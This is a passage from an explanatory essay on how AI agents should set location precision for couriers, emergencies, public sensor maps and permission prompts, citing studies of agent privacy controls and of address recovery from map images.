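A setting doesn't always do what its name suggests. In *GPS Accuracy Issue Between Channel and MQTT on the Meshtastic Public Map* on GitHub, a user reports choosing 729 metres for people nearby and 1.5 km for the public map, but the public map still showed the position to 729 metres. This is only one report, and the fault may not affect other versions. An agent could have found the fault in a minute by opening the map after saving the setting.

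Looking at a map isn't always enough to tell how precisely it reveals a location, because the image can hold more detail than a person can see. *Privacy Leakage from a Thousand Words* (2026) tested images of maps that show each address as a dot. On maps where each pixel covered 2.7 km of ground, the researchers' program recovered US addresses with a median error of about 2 metres, or about 1 metre when it also had a copy of the blank background map. This works because drawing software softens the edge of a dot by shading the pixels around it, and the shading depends on exactly where the dot's centre is.

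Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, raised the median error only to about 7 metres. Overlapping dots were harder to locate, and the program's estimates for them were sometimes far off. The tests used still images from three standard mapping programs, so an interactive station map may give different results. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to treat a zoomed-out map as a form of coarsening. If the site draws its dots from rounded coordinates, no one can recover anything more precise than the rounded point.

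### Tasks that need the exact place

Some tasks fail unless the location is exact. A courier needs the address and often the flat number, a taxi driver needs the right side of the street, and a network that times aircraft signals needs the position of the antenna. An agent that rounded these locations would annoy the user without protecting anyone, because the user has asked for something that requires the exact location.

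When a task needs an exact location, the agent can still limit who gets it and when. A shop needs only the town to say whether it delivers there, and doesn't need the street until the user places the order. The courier doesn't need the coordinates if it has the address. After the delivery, the agent shouldn't leave the address as a default in the user's account with the shop unless the user wants it there.

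In an emergency, the agent should send the best position it has and the accuracy radius, without stopping to ask about privacy. Limits meant for ordinary use can be wrong here. For example, Apple's *Limit precise location from mobile networks* describes an iPhone setting that may let a phone company find only the device's neighbourhood. That is a sensible restriction on the company's routine records, but an ambulance crew needs a more precise location.

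An agent that has saved only coordinates with two decimals could send help to a point 700 metres from the house, which is another reason to keep the exact value separate and to label the rounded one. The risk also arises when some internet phone services ask, in an ordinary settings form, for an address to give to the emergency services. An agent that usually coarsens locations must enter that address in full and update it when the user moves.

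### When to ask and when to proceed

Kochar and colleagues propose privacy controls that cover when an agent may be present, what it may collect, how it may use the data, whether it may stay after the task, and what it may decide alone. They start from the premise that a request permits the agent to use only the data that task needs. They list the user's current location among the data an agent may collect only if the task needs it.

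Users can sort the actions an agent might take alone into tiers by how sensitive the data is, how serious the consequences are, and whether they are reversible. Kochar and colleagues built a travel-booking agent to test this. When the platform's defaults counted as consent, four of six actions went ahead without the user's approval. With the proposed controls, the agent asked before doing anything the user hadn't explicitly allowed, and declined the action if the user wasn't there to answer.

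When an agent fills in a location setting, it can often choose a version that is easy to improve later, unlike when it buys a non-refundable ticket. The table applies the three tests to location on that basis.

| Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A private recipient, and a coarse value is enough | Enters the coarse value and mentions it afterwards |
| A private recipient, and the requested task needs the exact place | Sends it to that recipient only |
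| A public map that the user asked to join, and a coarse value serves the task and fits many people | Enters the coarse value and says what the map shows |
| A public map, and the task needs a value that fits few people | Asks before publishing |
| A public listing that the user didn't ask for | Leaves it off |
| The user isn't there to answer | Keeps the entry private and leaves the question for later |

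This approach is more permissive than the travel-booking agent, which would ask whenever the user hadn't covered a case in advance. The difference seems justified when the user has asked to appear on the map and a wrong choice would do little harm. It would not be justified for an exact home address, because copies stay in circulation after the user corrects the entry.

Users can't count on having such controls yet. Kochar and colleagues checked the documentation of 30 AI products in October 2026, but didn't test whether the controls worked. Of the 28 products to which the question applied, 19 let someone require approval before an agent acts. Only 40 per cent of all the settings they found had a documented default. MCP has no field for privacy preferences, so the researchers' prototypes put them in a general-purpose field, where they have no effect on tools that aren't built to read them.

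### Agents may misjudge what a task needs

An agent could follow every step and still get the tolerance wrong. The privacy software in *ToolMinimize* removed required addresses from map requests, and the documentation for many hobby tools omits the location's purpose. The agent is just as likely to provide too precise a location, because it may accept a form's stated requirement for five decimal places.

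If a value is too coarse, the forecast is for the next valley or the receiver fails to synchronise, and the agent can add a decimal place. Excess precision goes unnoticed because everything still works. This difference favours starting with the coarse value, provided that the agent tests the tool afterwards and keeps checking for as long as a fault might take to appear.

When an agent can't find out what a tool needs, it can stop, go ahead, or ask. *ToolMinimize* offers similar options for calls that its software can't safely rewrite, and blocks those calls by default. Blocking suits a public map, where a day's delay harms no one, but it would be a poor rule when someone needs directions to a hospital.

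### Too many questions

People stop reading questions that come too often. Kochar and colleagues warn that agents could repeat the web's experience with cookie banners. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that constant requests defeat the purpose of having an agent. They asked 203 people to imagine training a future assistant and to say which data it could share with which tools. People chose "always share" in 50.8 per cent of decisions about weather tools and 54.8 per cent of those about lighting control. These figures cover every kind of data the tools requested, but they suggest that the agent would not need to ask again after about half of such decisions.

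Users' answers are also unreliable. Participants shared unneeded data 78 per cent of the time when they thought it was necessary, and about 38 per cent of the time when they recognised that it was not. This is another reason for an agent to work out what a task needs before it asks.

Under this procedure, the agent asks the user about only one of the three example settings, the village sensor. It could ask even fewer questions by predicting the answers. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted people's choices with 85.1 per cent accuracy, and 94.4 per cent where it was most confident. An error rate of about one in seven is tolerable for a lighting schedule, but even one in eighteen is too high for a home address on a public map. A prediction about whether someone would share their "location" also doesn't show how many decimal places they had in mind.

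The agent should apply a remembered answer only to similar tools. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the same survey data, notes that people agree to share their location with one app and refuse to share it with another, and concludes that a single default for everyone won't work. If a user lets the agent send their neighbourhood to a weather service, the agent can't infer from this whether they would share it on a public map.

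### Coarse data makes shared maps worse

The objection from map users is the hardest to answer, because an agent's default could harm street-level studies more than individual owners' caution does now. If thousands of owners let the same agent set up their sensors, and it rounded every home's coordinates to two decimal places, maps of whole towns would lose their street-level detail, and most owners would probably never change the setting.

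Chapman's guide also presumes that environmental data should be public and treats each restriction as something to justify and review. By that standard, even when a task tolerates a coarser location, an agent should coarsen it only as far as the owner's privacy requires. In a dense city, that would favor more precision than step 4 gives.

There are two reasons to start with the coarsest value anyway. First, the agent can't foresee what else an observer will know, so a group of possible owners that looks large today may shrink when the owner's name appears on a club website. Second, owners are already moving their pins, as Keister describes, and researchers can't tell which ones have moved. A point labelled with a known error is easier to work with than an unlabelled one that might be exact or a street away.

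Even if networks kept exact positions for approved research, some owners would refuse to take part, and a few street-level studies would have too few sensors.

### Some owners want to be found

Some owners want to publish their exact location. A radio club may want visitors, and a campaigner measuring smoke from a factory may want the map to show that the sensor is next door. An agent should follow a clear instruction to do this. It can mention once what the map will show, but it shouldn't argue or quietly round the coordinates, since a hidden change would mislead both the owner and the people who use the map.

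The owner's instruction covers only what the owner meant to share. Someone who puts a station's address on a club website hasn't agreed to publish a live trace from the car. Someone else in the house may also not want the address published, and if the agent knows this, it should raise the objection with the owner before publishing.
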